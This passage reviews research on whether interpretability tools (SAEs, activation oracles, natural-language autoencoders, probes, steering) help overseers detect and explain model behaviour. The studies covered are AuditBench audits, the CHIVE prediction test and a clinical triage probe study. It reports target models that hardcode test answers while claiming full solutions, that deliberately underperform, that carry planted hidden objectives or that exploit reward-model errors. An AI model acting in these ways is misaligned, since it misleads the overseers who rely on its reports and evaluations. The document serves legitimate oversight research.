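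In other cases the investigator had good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model hardcodes answers to the tests when a programming problem is impossible, then presents the result as a full solution. The SAE tool returned a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never checked how the model handled test cases. Another model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this behaviour, but investigators mistook it for sycophancy.

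A judge who already knows the answer can easily see that a feature about programming formats is relevant, but the investigator has to work out the answer from a list of mostly irrelevant features. Passing the second test therefore shows only that a tool's output is consistent with the right hypothesis, but an overseer needs the output to suggest it. The clinicians in the X-ray trial had the same trouble with heatmaps over the bones.

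### Negative uplift

An ideal investigator could never do worse with a tool than without it, for the same reason that free information cannot hurt an ideal decision-maker. It could always ignore the tool and follow its best chat-only strategy. This holds even if using the tool takes up part of the budget, because an ideal investigator would use it only when the result was worth that share of the budget. The honesty steering tool replaces the ordinary chat tool and returns a steered reply with every normal one, but the investigator could still ignore the steered replies.

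When a tool has negative uplift that chance can't explain, the fault must therefore lie in how the investigator responded to the tool. The size of the loss is the minimum harm that response did. Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 22.3% of runs with steered replies, and would have succeeded in about 35.5% if it had ignored them. Its reaction to them lowered its success rate by at least 13.2 points, and by more if the replies contained anything useful.

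A tool's output can be informative even when its uplift is negative. With Petri, success fell by 4.6 percentage points overall, but the investigator found a different set of behaviours. On the models that defer to users who are wrong, it succeeded in 41 of 64 runs with the summaries and 17 with chat alone. On the models that withhold information to protect animals, it succeeded in 37 with the summaries and 60 with chat alone. Across both behaviours, the success rates were almost identical, at 61% with the summaries and 60% with chat alone.

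An overseer might make two independent runs on each model and need only one to succeed. Two runs with chat alone would then find these behaviours about 73% of the time, compared with about 85% for one run with chat alone and one with the summaries. The contrast between the tools is especially clear for these two behaviours, so the gain would probably be smaller for others. Even so, a tool that lowers average success when investigators always have it can be useful for a second run.

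### Human auditors

AuditBench uses an agent because human audits are slow and people can't repeat one once they know the answer. The paper describes an earlier game in which three of four human teams found an objective that other researchers had planted in a model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that success had depended heavily on access to the model's training data, so it reveals less about what interpretability tools contributed. *Auditing games for sandbagging paper*, by Jordan and Joseph, summarises a blinded exercise at the UK AI Security Institute. The human team could not reliably tell which of five models were deliberately underperforming on tests, and struggled to judge how far to trust its probe results.

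People can also catch some of what an agent misses. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind audit of five models, three of which they had trained to misbehave openly. A human working with an automated agent judged all five correctly in under two hours. The agent's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three models trained to misbehave.

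The agent had found the evidence for the other two. It almost always flagged the misbehaviour in its summaries of individual conversations, but lost the flags when it condensed about 2,100 conversations per model into one report. The human found the misbehaviour by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. Unlike AuditBench, this audit included two benign models, and the auditor gave each a less than 50% chance of being bad. With only five models and one auditor, the audit gives no useful estimate of how often this kind of audit would raise a false alarm.

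### Have stronger investigators narrowed the gap?

*AuditBench* suggests that the gap may narrow as agents improve, but all its results come from Claude Haiku 4.5. Later studies changed the investigator, the tools and the target models together, so it is hard to say what a stronger investigator would do with the same tools. They do show that stronger or different investigators still misuse their tools.

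The clearest case is the planted objective that the three human teams found. The target exploits known errors in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. It has dozens of odd habits as a result, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, and the auditor has to find their common cause. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that solved this game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the figure to 42%, which closed some of the gap without a better model or tool.

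Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a newer auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to test natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents that had this tool but no training data found the cause 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. SAEs did not help reliably. They produced features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, whereas the natural language descriptions sometimes explicitly identified the habit as a known reward model bias. Such descriptions gave the agent a hypothesis, which Claude Haiku 4.5 had often failed to form from the evidence.

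Yet the newer auditor still did worse when it could search the data from every stage of the target's training than when it could search only the text from the first stage, which included the documents that had planted the objective. Agents with all the data could have made the same searches, but they seemed to assume that the problem had arisen in later training and mostly looked there. For agents with only the first-stage text, searching worked so well that the activation descriptions were "almost a distraction".

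Wang and colleagues found negative uplift with another auditor, Gemma 4 31B. They used it to examine 163 models with planted biases about patients' sex, age or race, and a judge scored its description of each bias from 1 to 5. Honesty steering, SAE features and a newer relative of the logit lens all improved its descriptions of the racial bias, but honesty steering lowered its average score on the age bias by 0.21. The researchers chose this auditor partly for its low cost, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest investigators. It does show that honesty steering can worsen the performance of auditors other than Claude Haiku 4.5.

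Better tools have produced clearer gains. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AuditBench's investigator a new tool, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe its own learned behaviour. They trained these weights on about 600 other models with known behaviours, all derived from the same Llama model as AuditBench's models. With this tool, the investigator succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best of the earlier white-box tools.

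The size of that lead is uncertain. In AuditBench's latest results, scaffolded text completion alone reaches 58.0%. The researchers had retrained the KTO models for these results after finding that faulty training data had caused many of them to write the user's next message as well as their own. The adapter also requires hundreds of models with known behaviours built from the same starting point, which a developer could make but most outside auditors could not.

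In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) improved the descriptions of activations by combining information from several layers and positions and by reducing false claims. Their autoencoders did better on tests based on auditing tasks, such as recognising that a misleading hint had influenced a model. Scores on all the tests rose early in training, but scores on some of the auditing tests could fall as training continued.

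## CHIVE: predicting how prompt changes alter behaviour

Researchers planted every flaw in Pando and AuditBench, so neither shows whether the tools help with flaws that nobody planted. An overseer often starts with odd behaviour in an ordinary conversation and wants to know why the model did it.

In August 2026, Adam Karvonen and three colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme built a test around such cases. Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's behaviour, so they judged an explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when the prompt changes. Their pipeline, described in *Would this change your answer?*, is called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits).

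### From an odd answer to a tested claim

The pipeline has four steps: sample, screen, investigate and verify. For the main evaluation, the researchers gave each model 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and sampled 30 responses per prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 then screened the responses for unexpected behaviour. For each behaviour worth pursuing, it wrote a yes-or-no question that another model could answer from a single response. The question then stayed fixed, so the researchers could compare how often the behaviour occurred under different prompts.

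One prompt was a request for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min. So randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. The range was wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

In the third step, Opus 4.6 edited the prompt, sampled 30 new responses and measured the change. Renaming the two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut the error from 26 of 30 responses (87%) to 1 of 30 (3%). With "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. Gemma still made the error in 93% of responses when shown the function without the rest of the script, which ruled out the surrounding code as the cause. Gemma had apparently relied on what the names suggested instead of following the arithmetic.

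Finally, a judge scored how well the experiments supported the explanation, and the researchers kept investigations that scored at least 8 out of 10. Each investigation cost about $1.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

The researchers judged claims only by the measured outcomes, because a model wrote the explanations and they could be partly wrong. From each investigation they drew up to four claims that a particular edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and false if it had changed it by at most 15. By that standard, the claim about renaming both parameters is true and a claim about removing the surrounding code would be false. Asking Gemma to look for bugs cut the error rate from 87% to 43%, a 44-point change, so a claim about that edit would count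 as neither.

The false claims are plausible, because Opus 4.6 had picked each edit as worth trying. The researchers also removed claims whose cause was vague, whose edit changed several things at once, or whose result did not reproduce. That left 1,294 claims about Gemma, 682 of them true.

### The predictor and its tools

A second model, the predictor, reads a transcript and one claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. In the main experiments, the predictor was Claude Opus 4.8. One version had only the transcript, while the others could also make up to five calls to one of three tools.

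An activation oracle, the question-answering model from AuditBench, takes another model's activations and a plain-language question as input. Its training includes answering questions with known answers and predicting the words before or after the point where the activations came from. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) reported in *Activation Oracles* that such oracles matched or beat the best existing interpretability methods on auditing benchmarks. In CHIVE, the predictor chooses a stretch of the transcript and writes its own question about it.

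An oracle can often answer by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and reasoning from that text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) calls this shortcut text inversion. Such an answer doesn't help a predictor that already has the text.

Both halves of a natural-language autoencoder (NLA) are adapted from the model under study. The verbalizer receives a single activation in place of a word and describes it, and the reconstructor tries to recover the activation from the description alone. If h is the original activation and ĥ the recovered one, training minimises the average of

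‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on summaries that Claude had written, then rewarded the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small errors. They also penalized it for drifting from its initial writing style, which keeps the descriptions readable.

This reward does not require a description to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. In CHIVE, the predictor chooses up to 32 transcript positions per call and gets a description for each, for a total of up to 160 descriptions per claim.

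The SAE works on the same positions. At each one, the predictor sees the labels of the 15 most active features, so five calls can return 2,400 labels.

### No tool improved the predictions

The main measure was AUROC, the area under the ROC curve. It is the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the cutoff between "yes" and "no". For example, Bauer and colleagues tested an oracle that almost always answered "no" to questions about sycophancy. Its accuracy was 50%, but its AUROC was 0.83 because it usually favoured "no" less strongly when the right answer was "yes".

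The table gives the AUROC of three predictors on the Gemma claims.

| Predictor has | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool raised any predictor's score. Gemini did much worse with the NLA and the SAE. As with the negative uplift in AuditBench, the loss came from how Gemini used the tools' output.

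The researchers tried several ways to overturn the result. No tool helped when they replaced Gemma with Qwen3-8B, a smaller open model. Allowing 2 to 10 calls, or 16 to 64 positions per call, changed Opus 4.8's AUROC by −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. Giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts did not help either. The researchers also rewrote the prompts by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool.

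The result also held for all 4,433 claims about Gemma before filtering, and for a version of Qwen3-8B that wrote out its reasoning. The tools didn't help even on the 933 claims about which the predictor had been unsure, where the transcript-only AUROC was 0.78. They had more room to help there than overall, where visible reasoning had raised the transcript-only AUROC to 0.87 and might have left them little to add.

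### Changing an answer without improving it

Opus 4.8 did not simply ignore the tools. It switched its yes-or-no answer on about one claim in ten with the activation oracle or the SAE, and on about one in eight with the NLA. Every switch on a yes-or-no question either corrects a mistake or creates one. If a share f of the answers switch, and a share c of those switches are corrections, accuracy changes by

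f(2c − 1)

A tool raises accuracy only if more than half of the predictor's switches are corrections. The published percentages imply roughly these counts for the 1,294 claims.

| Tool | Answers switched | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | 130 | 60 | 70 | −1 point |
| NLA | 170 | 71 | 99 | −2 points |
| SAE | 138 | 56 | 82 | −2 points |

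Some answers might have switched even if the predictor had just read the same transcript twice, but chance would not explain why most switches went from "the edit matters" to "the edit has no effect". With the NLA, accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, while accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%. The NLA made Opus 4.8 less likely to accept claims but no better at telling true ones from false ones, so AUROC barely moved. An overseer who wants to accept fewer claims can do so without a tool, by requiring a higher probability before accepting one.

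Two cases from earlier runs show how this happened. In the first, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The claim was that adding a requirement to reply in natural language would change the recommendation. None of the NLA's descriptions mentioned whether a model can generate text. The predictor concluded that the added requirement would have no effect and lowered its probability for the claim from 0.50 to 0.25, which was the right direction.

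In the second, Gemma had to introduce a story headlined "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", and it invented an elaborate history of secret charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity. The NLA's description at the word "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, so the predictor again predicted no effect and wrongly lowered its probability from 0.34 to 0.20.

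In both cases the predictor treated the lack of a relevant description as evidence that the edit would not matter. That is very weak evidence, because the NLA almost never describes causes. The researchers had a model check the NLA outputs for 479 true claims for explicit statements that the edited feature caused the behaviour. It found one for only 3 claims, or 0.6%. Even if such statements never appeared for false claims, their absence should lower a probability of 50% only to about 49.8%. Checking the descriptions of every token raised the share of claims with such a statement from 0.6% to only 1.2%, so a poor choice of positions was not the reason it was low.

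Other outputs were misleading. In one transcript, Gemma looked up the streaming channel "xqc", which the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. The NLA's descriptions were about famous streamers, so the predictor inferred that Gemma had picked a well-known name and wrongly lowered its probability, from 0.56 to 0.32, that changing the default would affect the behaviour.

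Weaker clues were more common. A judge found at least one clue in favour of the claim for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Taken alone, such a clue would raise the probability that a claim is true from 50% to about 61%. But adding the clues to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by just 0.001, because the transcript already contained most of that information. In the notation used for Pando, I(Y; W | Z) appears close to zero for these clues.

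*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mixture in the released NLAs, including one for Gemma 3 27B. The source text contradicted or did not support 76.3% of that NLA's claims. Yet a model that saw only the descriptions picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates 98.2% of the time. As with the SAE labels in Pando, a description of the text does little to help a predictor that has already read it.

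This may also explain why the same kinds of tools have done better on some planted flaws. Training a flaw into a model can leave a concept in its activations that appears nowhere in the prompt, and an auditor can notice the mismatch. In CHIVE the cause is usually visible in the prompt, and the predictor has to work out whether it affects the model's behaviour.

### Objections to the test

Anyone who can run Gemma can check a CHIVE claim by making the edit and sampling 30 more responses, so even a tool that predicted the outcome perfectly would save an overseer very little work. The researchers accept this and treat the task as a proxy for questions that are harder to check, such as whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested.

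Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, discussed the proxy's limits in a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the work. Marks considered the test fair and the result a reason to think less of the tools, but saw the strongest case for interpretability in situations where behaviour alone reveals little. For example, if a model avoids seriously harming someone because it recognises a test, researchers would struggle to build a more realistic scenario for comparison. A reader added that some CHIVE behaviours might be habits learned from correlations in the training data, with little internal processing for a tool to detect.

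In their post on *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers note that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated ones may have clearer internal representations. Overseers also often use these tools to learn what a model believed, rather than what it would have done under another prompt. But the two are hard to separate. Learning that a model considered it legitimate to bypass a permission is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed it otherwise. The tools did not help with claims about what would have happened under different conditions, even when those conditions were simple. The researchers therefore recommend treating causal claims from these tools as suggestive evidence only.

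The test also limits predictors to reading activations. It excludes steering and activation patching because changing a model's activations can come close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (Im, Oldfield and colleagues, 2026) uses such methods to study how models judge ethical dilemmas after a user suggests that the dilemma's author is in the wrong. The suggestion cut a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 72.3% to 62.5%, though a search found only 113 of 500 responses that openly acknowledged it. By changing activations, Im and colleagues traced much of the suggestion's influence to the wording of the question and to filler such as line breaks and punctuation. But their method needs the model's predictions under both prompts, so it helps explain an effect that is already known rather than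 predict a new one.

Nobody knows the best possible score with read-only access, since some effects may be unpredictable until someone runs the edit, but at least a small improvement over Opus 4.8 is possible. The researchers trained two Qwen models on tens of thousands of claims about their own behaviour, and the trained models beat Opus 4.8's AUROC on unfiltered claims by 0.015 and 0.033. Their predictions did not seem to depend on special access to their own activations, since a Llama model trained on the same claims about Qwen3-8B predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did.

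Another objection is that these tools are better at suggesting hypotheses than at testing them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend NLAs partly for suggesting hypotheses, and in one of their cases NLA output led them to faulty training data that had made Claude reply in Russian to an English prompt. The CHIVE researchers took four such cases, described each behaviour without its cause, and asked two older Claude models to list their five best guesses at the cause. The cause the NLA had suggested was among the first three guesses in 74 of 80 lists.

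This only partly answers the objection. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and four published cases are a small sample. One of them, that Claude plans its rhymes in advance, repeats a finding other researchers had already published, so it may have been in the models' training data. The researchers also accept that a tool could be useful for scanning thousands of transcripts or for guessing what someone has trained into a model. But CHIVE tests the work that remains once an overseer has a specific behaviour and a list of plausible causes, which is to tell those causes apart.

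### Later studies

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used the CHIVE pipeline for part of its training data. The researchers trained Qwen3.6-27B to take on a separate role, the observer, and answer questions about its own conduct. On tests that included sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907. An outside model that read the transcripts scored 0.828, and an activation oracle again did no better, at 0.796.

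Unlike the CHIVE paper, this study found signs that a model has privileged access to facts about itself. Two outside models trained on the same data as the observer scored only 0.684 and 0.647. But both did much worse than the outside model that had no such training, so their low scores may have a cause other than a lack of access. The scores measure each method on its own, and an overseer who already has the transcript might gain much less by adding the observer.

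Bazzani and Mossing built a test closer to CHIVE's. They showed Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with a symbol beside each right answer, followed by one with the symbol beside a wrong answer. When the model got the last question wrong, a judge used an NLA's description to decide whether the symbol had caused the mistake. Their improved NLAs did no better on this test, and training them for longer didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

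They also found that the NLA's descriptions helped Qwen3-8B, which was usually better at identifying an essay writer's native language from them than from the essay itself. Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the essay, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was with either. Similarly, when the CHIVE researchers trained Qwen3-8B to explain its own behaviour in writing, its explanations improved the predictions of the weakest models that read them and worsened those of the strongest. All three of CHIVE's main predictors were strong readers, and no people took part, so its null result may not hold for overseers who get less out of a transcript.

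## Clinical triage: an accurate internal signal and few corrected errors

In CHIVE, a strong reader learned almost nothing new from the tools. The signal looked far better in *Interpretability without actionability*, a medical study from March 2026. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe that separated dangerous patient messages from harmless ones almost perfectly, although the language model it was reading seemed to miss more than half of the dangerous ones. They then tried to use the model's internal signals to improve its answers, and mostly failed.

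### The cases and the probe

The researchers used 400 short patient cases, 144 of which physicians had judged to contain a hazard, such as a drug interaction or an obstetric emergency. They asked two models whether each case contained a hazard that required action. A program counted a detection if the reply contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". By this measure, Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, detected 65 of the 144 hazards (45%) and raised 40 false alarms on the 256 benign cases. Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, detected 51 hazards and raised 78 false alarms.

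Basu and colleagues trained a probe on each of Qwen's 28 layers and tested it on cases left out of its training. The best probe had an AUROC of 0.982. They subtract Qwen's detection rate, 0.451, from this figure and call the result a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions.

### Four attempts to correct the answers

In Steerling, the researchers overwrote the activations of the 20 concepts most closely associated with each type of hazard. In Qwen, they trained an SAE, found 3,695 features associated with hazards, and held the top 20 at their average level in detected hazards.

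The other two methods were nearly identical. Both took the average activations for hazards Qwen had detected, subtracted the average for hazards it had missed, and added the resulting direction to Qwen's activations as it wrote. The paper calls the layer 22 version activation patching and the layer 23 version truthfulness separator vector (TSV) steering.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections disrupted |
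|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts (Steerling) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| SAE feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| TSV steering, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| TSV steering, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
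| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The Steerling figures cover only the half of the cases that a physician wrote. Of the interventions on hazard concepts, setting them to zero worked best, which is the opposite of what should help. Setting random concepts to zero corrected more errors.

The SAE result is hard to interpret because the edit may never have taken effect. An SAE never reproduces activations exactly. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) reports an error of about 14% to 34% for the SAEs it used. Passing activations through an SAE would therefore normally alter at least a few answers, yet none changed, even with random features. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but they describe no test on a behaviour known to respond to steering, which could have ruled out a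 failed edit.

TSV steering at strength 10 raised Qwen's detections from 65 to 80. Even this may overstate the improvement, because the researchers computed the steering direction from the same 144 hazards they tested it on, and they ran out of computing time before trying a random direction at that strength. They also sampled Qwen's baseline answers at random but had the steered model always choose the most likely next token. If they compared the two directly, some answers would have changed even without steering.

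More seriously, the paper does not report how steering affected the 256 benign cases. A change that made Qwen call every message an emergency would correct all 79 misses and disrupt none of the 65 detections. Without the number of false alarms, readers cannot tell whether steering made Qwen better at distinguishing emergencies from benign cases or only more likely to call any message an emergency.

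### The 53-point gap

Subtracting a detection rate from an AUROC has no clear meaning because a detection rate, unlike AUROC, depends on the cutoff and doesn't count false alarms. For a yes-or-no answer, AUROC is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign cases correctly cleared. Qwen's AUROC is therefore (0.451 + 0.844) / 2 = 0.648, which is 33 points below the probe's.

The best probe classified 96.25% of the cases correctly. It made 15 errors, so it missed at most 15 hazards and detected at least 90% of them. Its detection rate was therefore 44 to 55 points higher than Qwen's. The original subtraction was invalid, but this comparison of detection rates is valid and happens to give a similar number.

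The scoring of Qwen's answers matters more. The prompt said a care coordinator had shared the message, so Qwen often gave advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", which the phrase list did not include. With a refined list, Qwen's detections rose from 65 to 105, and the difference in detection rates shrank to between 17 and 27 points. Some scoring errors may remain, because 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, and a good reply to those might not contain any urgent phrase.

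Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring problem affects steered and unsteered answers equally and so does not bias the measured effect of steering. This holds only if steering doesn't change Qwen's wording. If it changed "contact the patient's provider" to "contact your provider", the program would count the hazard as corrected. The steering direction came from cases this program had sorted, so it may partly represent a style of address.

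Triage scores also depend on the answer format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models on 60 cases and found that letting them answer in their own words instead of choosing a letter raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B by 17 points and lowered that of the larger Gemma 3 12B by 10.

### Hazards or sources?

Half of the 400 cases were vignettes written by one physician, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes. The vignettes contained 132 of the 144 hazards, and the real messages contained 188 of the 256 benign cases. A probe that labelled cases by source alone, with every vignette a hazard and every real message benign, would correctly label 92% of hazards and 73% of benign cases, giving an AUROC of 0.83.

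The paper reports Qwen's answers separately for each half, but the probe's results only for all cases combined. Qwen detected 62 of 132 hazards in the vignettes and 3 of 12 in the real messages. Its AUROC by the calculation above was about 0.57 in the vignettes and 0.58 in the real messages, so mixing the two sources inflates Qwen's overall figure of 0.648 too.

The probe's overall AUROC still limits how badly it could have done within each half. There are 144 × 256 = 36,864 ways to pair a hazard with a benign case, and an AUROC of 0.982 means the probe misordered about 680 of them. Even if all 680 came from the 8,976 pairs within the vignettes, its AUROC there would be 0.92. The source of the cases therefore cannot explain the whole result.

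The guarantee is much weaker for real messages, the kind a clinic would triage. Pairing each of the 12 real hazards with each of the 188 real non-hazards gives only 2,256 pairs, so if all the misranked pairs were among them, the AUROC on real messages would be 0.70. At the lower end of the probe's confidence interval, 0.968, there is no guarantee. The probe could also have missed all 12 real hazards at its usual cutoff and still misclassified only 15 messages overall.

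Even if the probe does separate hazards from benign cases, that would not show that Qwen itself identifies the hazards. The probe on the earliest layer already reached 0.96, before Qwen had done much processing of the text, so a classifier that only counts words might do nearly as well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found this in *False Sense of Security*, where they trained probes to recognise malicious prompts using malicious and benign examples from different datasets. Word-counting classifiers usually scored above 95% on those datasets. On the same Qwen model, one probe was right on 99.2% of new cases from those datasets but only 10.5% of the malicious prompts in another dataset.

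The evidence that models represent urgency is better. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took all 60 of their cases from one benchmark, and their probes separated emergencies from other cases with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00 in three models. However, only 28 cases were emergencies, and the researchers did not compare their probes with a word-counting classifier either.

### Why a signal can detect errors but not correct them

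A probe can use anything that varies with the property it detects, whereas steering has to change something that affects the output. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied the difference using a family of directions

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

scaled to length 1. Here Δμ is the difference between the average activations for two classes, such as true and false statements, Σ measures how activations vary within each class, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a number the researchers can choose. When λ is very large, w points along Δμ. As λ gets smaller, w turns away from dimensions in which examples of the same class differ widely. That makes the classes easier to tell apart, but it also turns w away from the line between their averages.

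They compared the directions at strengths that equally disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to Δμ than the best direction for detection was, in all three models. Basu and colleagues avoided the mistake of steering with the probe's own weights by using a difference of averages. But they used the difference between detected and missed hazards, which had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction separating hazards from benign cases.

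Another possibility is that signs of failure overlap with the computation a model needs to answer. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. None of 29 steering configurations reliably improved accuracy on 1,273 questions, although the same code did change how often the model refused requests. Removing the direction associated with these failures lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, whereas removing random directions made almost no difference. A small nonlinear network trained to adjust the activations raised accuracy by 2.8 points, so at least some of the failures could be corrected.

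Medical hallucination may follow the same pattern. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) detected it in four open models with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86 and found that the signal was spread redundantly across the network.

### How the available actions set a signal's value

A signal has decision value only if it can change an action, but Basu and colleagues never used the probe's score for a case to decide what happened to that case. They measured the effect of fixed changes to Qwen, so their results don't show the score's decision value.

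Steering with signals from Llama gained nothing, but Liu also tried withholding answers. A probe read Llama's activations after each answer, and the system withheld those the probe rated least reliable. Although the probe was weak, with an AUROC of 0.61 on the test questions, accuracy rose by 5.5 points to 72.3% when the system answered only 60% of the questions.

Whether withholding is worthwhile depends on what happens to the 40% of questions the system doesn't answer. The published figures imply that it would have got about 41% of them wrong, compared with 28% of those it answered. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and passing a question to someone else carries a loss of c, which includes that person's time and mistakes. If c is above 0.41, the system should answer everything, and if c is below 0.28, it should pass everything on. At this cutoff, the probe is useful only when c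 is between 0.28 and 0.41.

Instead of steering the model, a triage system could show flagged messages to a nurse, who can phone the patient. Basu and colleagues suggest this as future work, and AI developers already use probes to choose conversations for closer review. On the pooled figures, the probe would flag at least 129 of the 144 hazards and send the nurse at most 159 of the 400 messages. The best steering result was 80 detections, so the nurse would catch more hazards by recognising more than about 62% of those flagged. Even that rate isn't assured, since clinicians followed biased X-ray scores despite the heatmaps.

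Medical researchers have long distinguished a test's accuracy from its usefulness. *Quality assessment of diagnostic before-after studies* notes that even an error-free test may rarely change treatment, for example because patients can't get the treatment or are already receiving the best care.

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) measures this dependence in dollars for an AI tool that recommends urgency levels to emergency nurses. It estimates that a tool that made a department 5% more efficient would be worth up to $66.02 per visit to a crowded hospital that could use the time to treat more patients. The same improvement would be worth $8.00 to a hospital with no extra patients to treat, because it could only save on staffing.

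### What a trial with human reviewers would need to measure

*Beyond Accuracy* describes Fryback and Thornbury's framework, which divides the evidence for a diagnostic test into six levels: technical performance, accuracy, effect on the clinician's thinking, effect on treatment, effect on patients, and effect on society. The probe's AUROC is evidence of accuracy. A trial with nurses would have to show at least how the probe affects their thinking and the treatment given, and preferably how it affects patients.

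In one large trial, clinicians often did not fully follow sound advice, although the advice came from a language model's reading of medical records rather than from its activations. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), randomly assigned 103 clinicians in Kenya to work with or without the model's alerts. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the most serious alerts and rated 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered 716 of these responses unjustified, including at least 521 in which the clinician had not fully followed the advice.

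Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the alerts and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77, which favours the alerts, but the interval from 0.55 to 1.08 is also consistent with no effect. Clinicians with the alerts wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate treatment plans. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, and reported that these results required active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool. If the trial had measured only the quality of the alerts or the notes, the tool would have looked much more effective than it did from the patients' outcomes.

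A trial of the triage probe could randomly assign nurses to see each message with Qwen's answer alone or with the probe's flag as well. A third group should see flags from an ordinary text classifier. If that group did as well as the nurses who saw the probe's flags, access to Qwen's activations would have added nothing. The researchers would need to record which hazards nurses catch unaided, because flagging those has little value, and whether nurses become less careful with unflagged messages. They would also need to count unnecessary calls and the time spent on them, which the steering experiments left out.

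A trial should use real messages, with hazards as rare as they are in practice. Of the study's real messages, 6% contained a hazard, so a trial would need about 2,400 messages to include as many hazards as the original 400 cases did.

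## Activation probes that select conversations for closer review

No decision depended on the triage probe's score, but AI developers already run systems that act on such scores automatically. A probe scores every conversation, and the system sends any with a suspicious score to a slower, more expensive check by another model or a person, without anyone having to interpret the score or remember to use it.

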